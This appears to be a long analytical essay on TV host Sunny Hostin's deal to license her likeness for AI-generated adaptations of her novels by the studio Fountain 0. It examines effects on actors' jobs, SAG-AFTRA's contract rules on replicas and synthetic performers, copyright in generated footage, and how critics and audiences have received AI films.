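Fondacaro's NewsBusters post has the fullest transcript. He and The Western Journal are both hostile to Hostin, but their quotations match each other and OK! Magazine's almost word for word. They may still have left out parts of her defence. The subject probably came up because of Tilly Norwood, the AI "actor". BroadwayWorld's *THE VIEW Co-Hosts Sound Off on AI 'Actor' Tilly Norwood* describes the panel discussing Norwood's first interview but doesn't mention Hostin's deal.

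Hostin said that AI "cuts out the gatekeeping" and added, "You get to make your film. You get to have a director." Alyssa Farah Griffin asked whether such films have actors, and Hostin answered that she had licensed her image and might appear. A director would be at least one human job, but an adaptation might not give that job to anyone new, since Fountain 0 credits the Koosha brothers with directing its first film and Ash directed the second.

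Joy Behar asked how a cast of "robots" would help "the real Black community". Hostin corrected her, saying they were "AI images". The correction is accurate but does not help Hostin's case, because a studio that casts AI images still isn't paying actors to play those roles. Her better answer was that Black and Brown actors were already not getting the jobs, to which Behar replied, "Well, this makes sure they never will."

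Farah Griffin did not object to Hostin licensing her own face, but she worried that the deal was "closing the doors" to Black and Brown actors who might have played the other roles. Behar, whom Fondacaro describes as a longtime member of the Screen Actors Guild (now part of SAG-AFTRA), told Hostin to "force" the studios to make the films with real people. The transcript includes no suggestion of how Hostin could do this, and she had already spent years trying to persuade them.

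Behar and Hostin had disagreed about AI and work before. On the 21 May programme, according to RadarOnline's *The View's Joy Behar Warns AI Could Destroy the Country* (2026), Behar asked what the country's rulers would do when "80 percent of the world is out of work". Hostin said that young people should embrace AI "with structure" and that she did not think it would ever replace them. She said this before the deal was announced, though she may already have been negotiating it.

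Critics mostly accused Hostin of hypocrisy. Brad Slager, in a Mediaite opinion piece quoted by OK! Magazine, wrote that she had turned to an AI company to get hired, using technology that means fewer Black people will be hired. Other critics said she should have hired independent artists from minority groups. Hostin stands to gain from the deal whatever happens to actors, but her motive doesn't affect whether they lose work.

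Fondacaro disputes her premise. He points to the success of Jordan Peele and Michael B. Jordan, and says it is unclear whether Hostin ever offered her novels to Tyler Perry, who owns a studio. A few famous careers do not show that an ordinary project with Black characters is considered fairly. The question about Perry is more useful, because someone who blames biased executives would have good reason to try a studio run by a Black film-maker.

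### Expected jobs

The disagreement about Hostin's own novels comes down to a short calculation:

change in jobs = (p₁ − p₀) × J

J is the number of acting jobs on a production with a human cast. p₀ is the chance that somebody makes that production if there is no AI version, and p₁ is the chance if there is one. The result is an average, so a 5% chance of 40 jobs counts as two jobs.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, based on the assumptions that a human-cast film of "Summer on the Bluffs" would employ 40 actors and that p₀ is 0.05.

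| Effect of the AI version | p₁ | Change in expected jobs |
|---|---|---|
| It works as a proof of concept and doubles the chance of a human-cast film | 0.10 | +2 |
| It makes no difference | 0.05 | 0 |
| It looks bad and puts buyers off the story | 0.02 | −1.2 |
| It replaces the human-cast film | 0 | −2 |

Hostin's claim that the studios "just won't make these projects" implies that p₀ is zero. If so, an AI version of her novels cannot take away acting jobs on a human-cast version, because no such version would be made. Her record does suggest that p₀ is low. The Western Journal mentions another stalled project, a drama based on her legal career that Fox began developing in 2020. That project might also explain why she said she had been trying for six years.

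But p₀ was probably not zero. Amazon's series had a new showrunner as recently as February 2026, and studios do not usually appoint one to a project they have decided to drop. p₀ should also include the chance of an independent production. If Hostin had a 20% chance of raising the money for a small film with 20 actors, that route alone would provide four expected jobs, twice as many as the studio production in the table.

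Her plan for the finished film makes p₁ harder to raise. A streamer that likes an AI film could simply show it, and would then have little reason to pay for the same story again with actors. Let s be the chance that a streamer does this, and h the chance of a human-cast version if none does. Then:

p₁ = (1 − s) × h

If s is 0.5, h has to be 0.10 for p₁ to equal the original 0.05. An AI film with an even chance of a sale must therefore double the chance of a human-cast version in the cases where it fails to sell, to leave actors no worse off. That could happen if a streamer liked the story but not the generated faces. A short sample that nobody could release as a film would avoid the problem because s would be close to zero, but Hostin described a finished film, which would not avoid it.

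The sum also leaves out people who work on the AI film, such as the voice actors in "Gods Don't Give Gifts". If Fountain 0 was certain to make Hostin's film and hired six voice actors, performers would gain six jobs and lose two expected ones, even if the AI version ruled out a human-cast film. On these numbers, Behar's point holds only if work is counted in days instead of jobs. Forty actors working ten days each would work 400 days in total, and a 5% chance of that is 20 expected days. Six voice actors working two days each would work only 12.

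### Competition with other films

Hostin told Behar that she was "not the person putting them out of work". Even if that is true of her own novels, a cheap AI film could still take a place that would have gone to a different production with a human cast. The calculation then needs another term:

change in jobs = (p₁ − p₀) × J − d × K

If the rival production has 40 acting jobs (K) and each AI film displaces an average of one-twentieth of such a production (d = 0.05), the loss is two jobs. Even at that low rate, an AI version that succeeded as a proof of concept would create no net work.

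Films that resemble hers would be the most likely to be displaced. A channel that wants one Black summer romance a year could pay for one with a human cast, like Lifetime's "Love on the Vineyard", or license a generated film for much less. If it chose the generated film, the actors who lost work would largely be the people Hostin says she wants to help.

However, d can be negative. A popular adaptation of "Summer on the Bluffs" could persuade buyers that there is an audience for similar stories, and some of those buyers might hire actors. An AI film that hardly anyone watches would have little effect either way. One novelist's decision has a small effect, but if a hundred authors made the same choice and d were 0.05, they would displace five productions and 200 jobs, even though no studio had wanted any of their books.

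Tom Rogers told CNBC that Fountain 0's second film, "Odysseus: The Fall", was meant to benefit from excitement about Christopher Nolan's "The Odyssey" and let people compare the two, the Los Angeles Times reported. According to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Автор фильма об иранских протестах выпускает фильм "Одиссея"*, he also conceded that it could not rival Nolan's film. An AI film that relies on a famous human production for attention is unlikely to replace it, but a modest television romance has a much smaller advantage over AI films in spectacle and publicity.

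In their reported remarks about performers, the founders talk more about convenience than employment. NEWSru.co.il reports that the makers of "Odysseus" found digital characters easier to manage than live performers. Ash Koosha made a similar point when he joked about a star's agent not answering the phone. The share of profits he has promised could compensate performers who lend the studio their faces and voices, but not actors whose faces it never uses.

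### Is AI already costing actors work?

The available employment figures do not show whether the deal takes work from actors, because they do not separate out performers. Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, and production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, according to an article on AI and film production from Duke University. The article presents these losses as evidence about crews and other behind-the-scenes workers.

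The county figures are also poor evidence about AI. The fall began well before anyone could generate a watchable feature film. Writers and actors went on strike in 2023, streaming services have cut back on new series, and productions can leave Los Angeles for cheaper places without reducing the number of actors working worldwide. AI could account for some of the recent losses, but a total for one county can't show how much.

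A better test would compare performers whose work AI can easily replace with those whose work it can't. SAG-AFTRA's benefit funds collect contributions from producers, so they ought to have some of the necessary records. Suppose, using invented figures, that paid days fell by 30% among voice actors and 20% among actors on screen. The ten-percentage-point difference would be a rough estimate of AI's extra effect on voice work, if nothing else had affected the two groups differently. The study would miss work outside union contracts, where low-budget AI productions are probably most common.

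Performers' own accounts are more worrying but harder to quantify. The Los Angeles Times describes voice actors who say AI is taking their jobs and early-career actors who complain of lost opportunities and misuse of their likenesses, while the best-known stars earn millions from licensed copies. Understanding AI's *An AI "tsunami" is coming for Hollywood*, which draws on interviews with nine actors, directors and other creators, warns that artists without AI skills might soon lose work, but also describes faster production and new artistic possibilities. The interviews can show how AI affects these people's work, but they are too few to estimate how many others have lost work.

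Paul Schrader, who directed "First Reformed", was blunter. Asked in September 2026 about AI's effect on jobs, he said, "Those jobs are gone, babe," according to AV Club's *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*. That is only his opinion, but he is an established director willing to use generated actors in a film he might otherwise have made with people. If such a film had a 60% chance of being made with 40 actors, replacing them would eliminate 24 expected jobs, twelve times the loss in Hostin's case. Her defence works for stories that nobody would otherwise film, but it weakens as better-financed directors adopt the same method.

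### What SAG-AFTRA's contract requires

The union's main protection against this is its contract with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streamers. The current contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that 91.42% of votes were in favour, on a turnout of 19.25%. About 18% of eligible members therefore voted for it.

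The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms on AI. It is probably a close copy of the 18-page summary of the agreement, because its sentence on damages is identical to the one TheWrap quotes from that document. The full contract could be more precise.

The rules on replicas depend on who made them. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin on the previous contract, defines an "employment-based" replica as one created in connection with an actor's job on a film. An "independently created" replica is one that the producer did not make, such as one the actor already owned. The 2026 contract makes clear that a replica built from a film's ordinary footage, without a scan, still counts as employment-based.

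Producers already needed an actor's consent for many uses of a replica. Under the new contract, those starting a new film from July 2027 will also need it before using a replica to dub the performance into another language. They can still make some changes to a performance without asking again, but only within the script that the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene.

Actors can find it hard to refuse consent. SAG-AFTRA confirmed, in answers to members about the previous contract, that a producer may decline to hire someone who will not agree to a replica. A star can probably refuse and still be hired, but an actor with few offers may have to choose between accepting the scan and losing the job. Under the new contract, a producer who wants to scan an actor must have a business reason, but does not automatically have to disclose it.

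The previous contract let producers and actors bargain freely over the fee for an independently created replica. Producers must now pay at least the union's day rate, plus residuals (payments to actors when a film is shown again) if a human performance of the same kind would earn them. The Los Angeles Times described replica pay as equivalent to pay for an in-person performance, but the only minimum fee the summary gives for independently created replicas is the day rate, which could be far below what a leading actor would charge for the role.

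During a strike, a producer may not use a replica if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without this rule, studios could keep making films with copies of the people on strike. A producer who transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for the actor's protections unless the union approves the new owner and that company agrees in writing to honour those protections. Hostin would have to negotiate similar terms herself if the contract does not cover her.

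The contract gives actors less protection when their performances are used to train AI. A studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a publicly available AI model on actors' performances must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss it. The union can't veto the sale, and the summary mentions no payment to performers. Studios could therefore earn money from performances used to train a model that replaces the actors who gave them.

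### The test for generated characters

The contract calls a character made entirely with generative AI a "Synthetic". The character must clearly seem to be a human performer, but must not be recognisable as a particular real one, and a human must not provide its voice. The producer must also have hired nobody for the role.

The last condition matters for Fountain 0, which has already used Ash Koosha's altered voice for dialogue. If Hostin's heroines had invented faces but human voices, they might not count as Synthetics. It is unclear how far software could change a voice before an arbitrator decided that no human had provided it.

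Producers agree not to use a Synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise perform, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must notify the union first and bargain with it. They also have to show that the Synthetic is better for the film than either filming someone in person or using a replica of a real actor.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that producers usually justify Synthetics by pointing to scenes that are too dangerous or physically impossible for a person. He argued that a replica could perform those scenes just as well, and the union member it copies would have to consent and be paid. He accepted that a Synthetic might suit a character who is artificial in the story, but none of the four women at the centre of "Summer on the Bluffs" is artificial.

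TheWrap reports that the two sides did not define "significant additional value". A producer could argue that lower costs are valuable because they allow the film to exist. The union could answer that every cheap production would then meet that standard. A producer could also repeat Hostin's argument that nobody would otherwise have played the part.

If bargaining fails, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and seek damages not limited to what a human actor would have earned. The expected alternative was a fixed charge, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, under which producers would have paid into a union fund what a human performer would have cost. Studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not accept it.

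The fixed charge would have removed the saving on an actor's wages every time. Arbitration does so only if the damages are high enough. If a human actor would have earned $20,000 and the producer has a 50% chance of losing the case, the damages would have to be $40,000 to match the fixed charge on average, before legal fees. With a 20% chance of losing, they would have to be $100,000. Crabtree-Ireland expects the uncertainty itself to deter producers. He also thinks that bargaining and arbitration would take about a month, an expensive delay for a production that has booked actors and locations. Fountain 0 books neither, so a month would cost it much less.

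### Does any of this apply to Fountain 0?

It is unclear whether Fountain 0 has signed a SAG-AFTRA contract. If it has not, these rules do not bind it, however many actors a film might replace. It could invent every character except Hostin's without notifying the union. What it owes Hostin would depend on her licence and on state law.

Hostin's own membership of SAG-AFTRA is also not established. The union represents programme hosts and broadcast journalists as well as actors, so her television work could have made her a member. Her membership would not bind Fountain 0, but the union could still object to her conduct, because its rules generally forbid members to perform for producers who have not signed a union agreement. She might reply that she has licensed her likeness and is not performing, though this would be less convincing if she also recorded dialogue or acted out scenes for her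 replica to copy.

If the studio has signed, it must give notice and bargain over each invented character that meets the definition. Replicas of actors would require consent, at least a day's pay and possibly residuals. On a film with 40 parts, those payments could easily exceed the few tens of thousands of dollars that Fountain 0 reportedly spent on "Odysseus". Fountain 0 advertises films at close to no cost, so it has a strong reason not to sign.

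Whether the union's rules apply may depend more on the streamer than on the studio. If a streamer bound by the contract commissioned the adaptations, the union could argue that the streamer was the producer and had to justify each Synthetic. If it instead bought a finished film from a company that had not signed the contract, the rules might not apply, because someone else had already made the casting decisions. Hostin plans to make the film first and look for a buyer afterwards, which could avoid the union's test whether or not she intends it to.

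People who sell their faces to microdramas, the very short serials made for phones, have even less protection. If an AMPTP company starts making them on more than an experimental scale, the union can ask to discuss terms, and if the talks fail, it can publish advice for people negotiating on their own. That advice is unlikely to help someone offered $15 by a company outside the AMPTP.

Hostin could meet part of her co-hosts' objection in her own contract. She could require Fountain 0 to hire Black and Latina actors for the voices at union rates, and to license faces from working actors instead of inventing them. NEWSru.co.il reports that real actors and models were the basis for characters in "Odysseus", so the studio already knows how to do this. These terms would make the film more expensive, but the footage is cheap enough that a modest budget could still cover a cast. She could also keep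 the right to make a version with human actors. Otherwise, Fountain 0 could stop anyone else from filming the novels, including a streamer that wanted to hire a cast.

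## Could the films be owned, sold and watched?

Hostin plans to finish a film and then ask a streaming service to show it. A streamer usually pays for the exclusive right to show a film, so the seller must own something that other people may not copy. The streamer must also expect people to watch. US law gives generated images little protection, but an adaptation of Hostin's novels would be safer to buy than "Odysseus: The Fall", because she owns the story. Finding an audience looks harder. Reviewers disliked both of Fountain 0's films, partly for faults that would matter even more in a drama about friends and relatives.

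### Who can own generated footage?

PetaPixel's *The AI Film 'Dreams of Violets'* (2026) reprints screenshots from Fountain 0's first film with a note that they "can't be copyrighted because they are AI generated". The note is probably right about most of the individual images, but that doesn't mean anyone may copy the film.

In the leading case, Thaler v. Perlmutter, the AI developer Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that, by his account, his system had produced on its own. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The court did not rule out copyright in every work made with AI (IPWatchdog, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 2 March 2026 (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest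 Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). Thaler's case was unusually simple because he credited only the machine. Ash Koosha writes his films, plans the shots and chooses among the results, and the courts have not yet decided how much of that work counts as authorship.

The U.S. Copyright Office's notice of its January 2025 report, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), explains that copyright covers AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". That can happen if a human-made work is perceptible in the output, or if a person arranges the output creatively. Prompts alone are not enough, as the law blog Privacy World (2025) notes in its summary, but an author who merely uses AI as an assistant keeps the copyright, according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence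 and Copyrightability*. If Koosha wrote a screenplay and had Claude correct his English, he would therefore still own it.

The report does not bind the courts. But the Office decides what to register, and the owner of an American work generally needs its decision before suing for copying.

Jason Allen is now testing the Office's position on prompts in a federal court in Colorado. According to Mondaq, he used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, and the picture won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Office asked him to exclude the generated elements from his claim and rejected the claim when he refused (The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*). In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) argued that Allen had picked his favourite from an array of machine-made images and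 then "modestly revised" it with Photoshop and upscaling software. Both sides have asked the judge to rule without a trial, and the case was still pending in late November, according to *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026).

Koosha's method is close to Allen's. He also rewrites his instructions until he gets a clip he likes, then improves it with software. If the Office wins, picking the best of 64 clips will not make Koosha the author of that clip, and the studio could spend most of its computing budget on choices that give it no copyright in the individual shots.

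Fountain 0 could strengthen its copyright claim by putting human work into each shot that remains recognisable in the finished film. A hand-drawn storyboard might qualify if Kling followed its composition closely. A filmed performance might too, although it is unclear whether a court would protect an actor's gestures once a model had redrawn everything else.

Copyright is more likely to protect a film's editing than its generated shots. In 2023 the US Copyright Office accepted copyright in the text of "Zarya of the Dawn", a comic book with pictures from Midjourney, and in the selection and arrangement of its words and pictures, but not in the pictures themselves. It would probably take the same view of a film that a person had edited together from generated shots.

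### What could a rival copy?

The table uses an invented scene from the film of "Summer on the Bluffs", in which the godmother gathers the three women on her porch and tells them who will get the house. In this example, people wrote the screenplay, edited the scene and composed the music.

| Layer | Who could own it under US law | What a rival could lawfully take |
|---|---|---|
| Novel: Hostin's dialogue, characters and detailed plot | Hostin | The idea of an older woman choosing who gets her beach house |
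| Screenplay: a new quarrel between two of the women | The writer, or Fountain 0 by contract | The idea of a quarrel over a house |
| Generated shots: the porch, the clothes, the invented faces | Probably nobody, apart from recognisable human work | Most single images |
| Editing: a cut to the losers' faces before the name is spoken | The editor, or Fountain 0 by contract | The technique, but not the whole sequence |
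| Music: the theme under the scene | The composer, or Fountain 0 by contract | A similar mood or style |
| Face: Hostin's likeness as the godmother | Nobody has copyright in a face; Hostin controls its commercial use | Nothing for an advertisement without her written consent |

Anyone who uploaded the whole scene would infringe the copyright in the novel, the screenplay, the editing and the music, even if nobody owned any of the images. Russell v. Price (1979) supports this. A federal appeals court held that a company could not rent out the 1938 film "Pygmalion" without permission from the owners of George Bernard Shaw's play, which was still under copyright although the film's copyright had expired.

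The same person could probably take a silent three-second shot of the empty porch and use it in a holiday advertisement. A shot of one of the invented women is harder to judge. Copyright can protect a distinctive character from a novel, but a face that first appears in a generated clip may reflect very little of Hostin's description. A careful rival might still avoid using the shot, because outsiders can't tell which shots contain human work.

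A streamer can tolerate this gap in protection, because people pay to watch whole films and somebody would have the right to stop copies of this one. The gap matters more for posters, merchandise and short clips, where a single image has value of its own. "Odysseus" has weaker protection, because anyone may retell Homer's story and the studio can rely only on Koosha's words, editing and score.

Hostin's novels would therefore supply much of what makes the film worth buying, so she could reasonably ask for a higher fee. Her contract should also specify who will sue for copyright infringement. Normally only the copyright owner or an exclusive licensee can sue, and a streamer would want to know which of them is responsible.

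### Proving that the film is for sale

Before paying, a buyer's lawyers examine the chain of title, the documents showing that a producer holds every right needed to sell a film. For "Summer on the Bluffs", they would start with Hostin's publishing contract, which should show that she kept the film rights. They would then look for the agreement passing those rights to Fountain 0 and proof that Amazon's option had ended. If anyone wrote scripts for Amazon's series, the studio would have to buy them or avoid borrowing from them. One television writer's fee could exceed the cost of all the generated footage.

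The writer, editor, composer and any voice actors would each need to sign over their work. So would the photographers of Hostin's reference images, because a photograph usually belongs to the person who took it. Her likeness licence would have to cover trailers, advertising and every country where the streamer operates. It should bar Fountain 0 from transferring her likeness without her agreement, but with an exception for distributing the finished films, so that each sale doesn't require a new negotiation.

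A generated film also needs records that a conventional one does not. The buyer would want to know which models the studio used, what it uploaded to them and what people changed afterwards. When Fountain 0 registered the film's copyright, it would have to disclose the generated footage and exclude it from the claim. Sketches and drafts would help to show what people had contributed. The Czech news channel ČT24 reports that the team behind the AI-generated anthology "Gods Don't Give Gifts" has detailed design books, visual references and photomontages, which the film site IndieWire considered clear evidence of human authorship. IndieWire was discussing awards, but the same material could support a copyright claim.

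Distributors usually also require errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a film infringes copyright, invades someone's privacy or defames them. A policy for a small independent film typically costs several thousand dollars, more than Fountain 0 says it spent on all of "Dreams of Violets". The insurer bears the risk of a faulty chain of title, so it has the same reasons as the buyer to ask how the studio generated the images.

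The streamer may have its own rules. In August 2025 Netflix published guidance requiring companies that make programmes for it to get written approval before using generative AI in final footage or to create a performer's likeness. They were also not to generate anything that recreated identifiable features of works they didn't own. Under these rules, a film starring Hostin's replica would need approval for almost every scene. The guidance was for productions that Netflix had commissioned, so it might not apply in the same way to a finished film. But Hostin would then be asking for approval when changes were most expensive, and a streamer that objected to how the film was made could only refuse it.

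A buyer could also scan the film for accidental copying. *Can a Copyright Risk Detector for AI-Created Media Protect Artists and Studios?* (Cheng, 2026) describes a tool from the startup CopySight that scores images and video after checking them for faces, logos and other protected material. Such a tool might detect a famous logo on a beach towel, but it would be much less useful for finding a scene that a model had reproduced from an obscure independent film. It also couldn't show that Fountain 0 had bought the right to adapt the novel.

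### Lawsuits over training data

A perfect chain of title for Hostin's books would not settle whether Kuaishou had the right to train Kling on other people's films. Kuaishou does not appear to have published a full list of Kling's training data. PetaPixel's *'The Odyssey's' AI-Generated Competitor Is Bereft of Humanity* (2026) reports that Fountain 0 used Kling for every scene of "Odysseus". If it did the same for Hostin's films, it could not remove a few legally doubtful shots and keep the rest.

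US law on training AI models with copyrighted works is unsettled. In a draft report of May 2025, the Copyright Office said that copying works to train a model generally infringes copyright unless the developer has a licence or a defence. The usual defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, but the Office thought it weaker for commercial models whose output competes with the originals. Mondaq's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-opens The Door On The Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026) suggests that a formal version may now follow, because in June the Supreme Court let the head of the Office stay in her post for now, after the Trump administration had tried to remove her. Even a formal report would only be advice to the courts.

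Hollywood studios are already suing AI developers. On 23 November 2026, a federal judge in California signalled that he would probably let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. argue that Midjourney encouraged its users to generate infringing images (Clough, 2026, *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*). The same three studios sued MiniMax, a Chinese company with its own video model, in September 2025, so being based in China does not protect a developer from being sued.

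If a court ruled against Kuaishou over its training data, Fountain 0 might lose access to Kling or have to pay more for it, and a cautious streamer might refuse to show films that depended on it. The ruling would not automatically make every film generated with Kling illegal. The studio would be directly liable if one of its own shots copied protected expression from another work, even if nobody at the studio had seen the original. Hostin's films carry less of this risk than a space adventure would. A model trained on thousands of shots of women talking on porches is unlikely to reproduce one of them exactly, whereas a prompt for a masked space warrior can easily produce a famous character.

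Some developers promise to cover their customers' legal costs in copyright cases, but it is unclear whether Kuaishou has made Fountain 0 that promise. The studio could also switch to a model such as Moonvalley's Marey, whose developer says it trained the model only on licensed footage. Remaking a 100-minute film might cost about $38,000 plus labour. If the new model could match Kling's quality, that would be a small price for removing an objection that could prevent a sale.

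### How critics received the first two films

"Dreams of Violets" gave Fountain 0 a strong launch with a place at the Tribeca Film Festival. Happy Mag's *AI-made film enters prestigious Tribeca line-up* reports that Jane Rosenthal, the festival's co-founder, defended the film as "deeply human storytelling" and argued that AI had let its makers depict events they could not reach. Hostin could not easily make that second argument for a story set on Martha's Vineyard, where a crew could film.

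Many critics did not accept it even for "Dreams of Violets". Creith (2026), in *'Dreams of Violets' Review*, found the film's origins more interesting than the result, which he said landed at Tribeca "with a thud". He complained of muddy dialogue and felt little emotional connection to the characters. PetaPixel's writer had seen only the trailer but objected to its "wooden" expressions of sadness, and to a man who walks at normal speed while tear gas drifts behind him in slow motion. Tom Rogers had claimed that a prominent figure in independent film watched "Dreams of Violets" without realising that AI had made it. One unnamed viewer is weak evidence, but reviewers who know in advance that AI made a film are bound to look for mistakes.

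The film's subject provoked some of the hostility. The A.V. Club's *AI slop version of The Odyssey seeks to appropriate Christopher Nolan's publicity* repeats the site's earlier description of the film as "essentially an AI-generated snuff film". A film based on a beach read is unlikely to be described that way.

"Odysseus" is a better guide to how Fountain 0 handles a long story with a fixed set of characters. Andrew Webster reviewed it for The Verge on the day of its release, and SMARTmania gives a detailed summary. Several of his complaints concern ships and monsters, which Hostin's films would not need, but others would apply to four women talking in a house. Mouths didn't match the words and sometimes moved in silence. Characters paused unnaturally or burst out laughing for no reason. The story felt like a series of unrelated fragments, and a viewer who didn't know the poem would have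 learned little about Penelope's suitors until near the end.

SMARTmania also relays a complaint from Walker (2026), in *Someone's Made A 135 Minutes AI Slop Version Of The Odyssey*, that Odysseus looks different even in neighbouring shots. The complaint was about the trailer, and the studio had two more months to work on the film, but producers put their best shots in trailers.

Better tools could fix some of this. Kling's longer clips should make conversations less fragmented, and human voice actors would make the dialogue clearer. Koosha could also explain the plot earlier, which needs no new technology.

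The lifeless acting may be harder to fix. In October 2026 Elon Musk released the first seven minutes of another AI "Odyssey", which the director Dev Walker and the London company Wonder Studios made with Musk's video generator, Grok Imagine. Gulf News' *Elon Musk's AI Odyssey reviews* describes the film as polished, with impressive fleets and battles, but reports that critics found the characters glassy-eyed and cold. The Guardian gave it one star out of five. Musk had attacked Christopher Nolan's version, so some critics may have wanted to dislike his. Even so, a different team using a different model drew much the same complaint as Koosha. The flaw may be more noticeable in a summer drama, which has no sea battles to distract viewers.

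### Rentals and cinema tickets

Viewers can rent "Odysseus" only through a web browser on Fountain 0's site. SMARTmania reports that there is no app for smart televisions, and that Webster had to play the film on his phone and mirror it to his television. The studio does not appear to have published sales figures for either film. If sales were low, the awkward player or the price could be as much the reason as a dislike of AI.

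The films need relatively few viewers to recover the cost of their footage. If the footage for a 100-minute adaptation cost between $38,000 and $96,000, about 3,800 to 9,600 rentals at the studio's usual $9.99 would cover it, excluding wages, publicity, payment charges and Hostin's fees. A streaming service would judge the films differently because space on its home screen is limited. Even a film that cost little to make would be a poor use of that space if nobody finished it.

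There is little evidence so far of how AI films sell in cinemas. In China, a science fiction film whose title translates as "Sanxingdui: Future Memories" opened in October 2026. AI produced all of its images, some of its sound effects and its script, though the editor was human. ČT24 reports that it did far worse than expected, but gives no box-office figures. One Chinese film-maker told the news agency AFP that audiences won't buy a cinema ticket just because AI generated the film. They do watch AI-generated microdramas in large numbers, so they may object to paying for a ticket and sitting through a feature rather than to AI images themselves.

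"Gods Don't Give Gifts" opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* reports that about 31 people worked on it and that the voices and music are human. The director, Zack London, said the team had spent a year working 60-hour weeks. That is much more labour than Fountain 0 has reported for either of its films, so if the film succeeds, that would not show that two brothers working part-time could also succeed.

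The Los Angeles run will show little about demand. According to Inquisitr's *AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' opens in Los Angeles theater* (2026), it lasts until 10 December and is meant to qualify the film for awards, and the wide release follows on 22 January 2027. The producer, Edward Saatchi, told TheWrap that he was aiming for nearly 1,000 cinemas to start.

Saatchi's model is "Iron Lung", a film that the YouTuber Mark Fischbach distributed himself and that took more than $50 million worldwide. Fischbach has about 38 million YouTube subscribers and London has 1.6 million. If ticket sales rose in proportion to subscribers, London's film would take about $2 million:

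$50 million × 1.6 / 38 ≈ $2.1 million

This is only a rough benchmark, because "Iron Lung" was based on a popular video game and had human actors, and London has many followers on other platforms. But takings well above $2 million would suggest that an AI-generated feature can attract viewers beyond its maker's existing fans, while takings far below that would suggest that even people who enjoy free AI clips are reluctant to pay for an AI-generated film.

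### Does the AI label put viewers off?

Reviews and box-office results can't show whether audiences dislike a film because AI made it or because it is bad. Finding out requires an experiment in which everyone sees the same material but only some are told that AI made it.

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a study in which 696 people rated poems by famous poets and by an AI model. People who were told that AI had written a poem rated it lower, whether or not it had. Poetry is very different from a summer drama, and rating a poem costs nothing, but the result suggests that an AI label alone can lower people's opinion of a work somewhat.

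The closest figures for video come from advertising. In a 2026 Harris Poll cited by SMARTmania, 51% of Americans were at least somewhat comfortable with watching an advertisement that featured an AI spokesperson or an AI version of a person, which is close to what Hostin has licensed. But people choose to watch a film, while they only put up with advertisements, and being comfortable watching something doesn't mean they would pay for it. The poll also had no comparison group, so the other 49% may include people who dislike celebrity advertisements of any kind.

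SMARTmania also cites a 2026 study by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, in which marketing managers overestimated the popularity of AI advertisements by an average of 37 percentage points. Film producers have a similar interest in believing that audiences won't mind AI, so Fountain 0's own confidence is weak evidence that audiences will accept its films.

Saatchi said the makers of "Gods Don't Give Gifts" were presenting it to cinemas as animation because their first task was to make the owners comfortable. In November, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences rejected that description and ruled the film ineligible for the animated feature Oscar. Hostin would find it even harder to call her films animation if they showed lifelike women in a real Massachusetts town, and she has already told a national television audience that AI will make the films.

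Fountain 0 could measure the effect before spending much. It could show a trailer to two random groups, tell only one of them that AI had generated it, and ask who would rent the film. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups who would rent the film. The 7.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 20% would rent the film without the label and 15% with it, n is about 900 in each group, so the studio would need about 1,800 people in total. People who say they would rent a film often don't, so it would be better to offer them a real discount code and count how many use it.

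### Would Hostin's face help?

Hostin's face would attract attention. "The View" has drawn more than two million viewers a day in recent seasons. If 1% of two million people rented a film at $9.99, the film would take in about $200,000, enough to cover the footage and leave something for her fee and other costs. But the 1% is a guess, and viewers who enjoy Hostin's opinions may not want to see her in a romance.

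London's following is smaller but probably better suited to an AI film, because his subscribers already like watching generated video. Hostin's viewers tune in for a talk show, and in September they heard two of its hosts attack her plan. So a good result for "Gods Don't Give Gifts" in January would be weak evidence of how Hostin's film would do.

Hostin's face could even make the AI label harder for viewers to forget. They may stop thinking about how the studio produced a well-made generated film if they don't recognise anyone in it, but those who know Hostin from television will also know that she never performed the scene.

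ČT24 reports that the producers of "Gods Don't Give Gifts" promoted Grimes's role with advertising in Times Square, although her character is on screen for only a few minutes. A brief appearance brings most of the publicity of a leading role with much less risk, because there are fewer shots to get wrong. Hostin's likeness could likewise play a neighbour or a party guest, with the leading roles going to invented characters whom viewers can't compare with a real person.

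Much of Hostin's commercial value doesn't depend on the replica. Her name is on the novels, she can talk about the films on television, and she could record an ordinary filmed introduction, as Alfred Hitchcock did for his television series. To find out what the replica adds, Fountain 0 could test two versions of the trailer, one with her face and one with an invented character, both with her name in the title. This would take 1,800 people, the same number as testing the AI label, if the studio wanted to detect a difference of the same size. Finding out whether her face makes the label more or less harmful would take four groups and about 7,200 people, because the studio would be comparing one difference with another.
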